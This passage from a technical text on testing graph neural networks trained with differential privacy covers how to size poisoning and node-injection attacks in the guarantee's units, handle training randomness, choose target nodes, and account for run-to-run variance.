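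The size of an attack should be stated in the units of the guarantee, which are edges for edge-level DP and injected nodes for node-level DP. GAP's analysis counts directed edges, so a false link that works in both directions counts as two. Small attacks can test the guarantee itself. With node-level ε = 0.1 and a guarantee that covers the predictions, one, three and five injected nodes can multiply the average error by at most about 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, ignoring δ. A larger increase, confirmed over many training runs, would point to a mistake in the proof or the code. For an attack on the scale of DRAGON's 675 fake nodes, ε would have to be about 0.001 to guarantee that the error no more than doubles. At ordinary privacy budgets, an attack that large would test the model rather than the guarantee.

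An attacker who knows the defence should also prepare for its randomness. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaner graph while it trains. At first, their false edges worked only when the operator's training used the same random numbers as the attacker's. They solved this by training several stand-in models with different random numbers and picking one at random for each step of the attack. The same method should work for DP noise, and the final test should use noise the attacker has not seen.

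For poisoning, the attacker can differentiate through the training steps, as Metattack does, with the clipping included. If the operator limits the number of neighbours, the attacker should also try to fill those places with fake neighbours. When gradients fail, the attacker can try every possible edge around a single target and keep the most harmful. In their experiments, this was usually the strongest method against individual nodes. They also published their attacked graphs, which offer a quick first check. A model that fails on one of them needs no further testing, but a model that passes could still fail against an attack designed for it.

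The targets should include nodes with few neighbours, which GAP's noise affects most. Mujkanovic and colleagues drew 20 targets from each of six groups, ranging from nodes with one neighbour to nodes with 15 to 25, and set the number of changed edges in proportion to the target's number of neighbours. For a private model, the absolute number of changed edges also matters, because under group privacy one edge is one change whether the node has two neighbours or twenty.

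Results also vary widely between runs. In one *EvA* experiment on Cora ML, a standard attack with a budget of 20% left a graph network with an average accuracy of 50.1% and a standard deviation of 12.6 points. With five runs and that spread, the average would have a standard error of nearly six points, which is more than the private network lost to its noise on ogbn-arxiv. Private training adds more randomness, so a convincing test would need many runs that vary both the noise and the training nodes.
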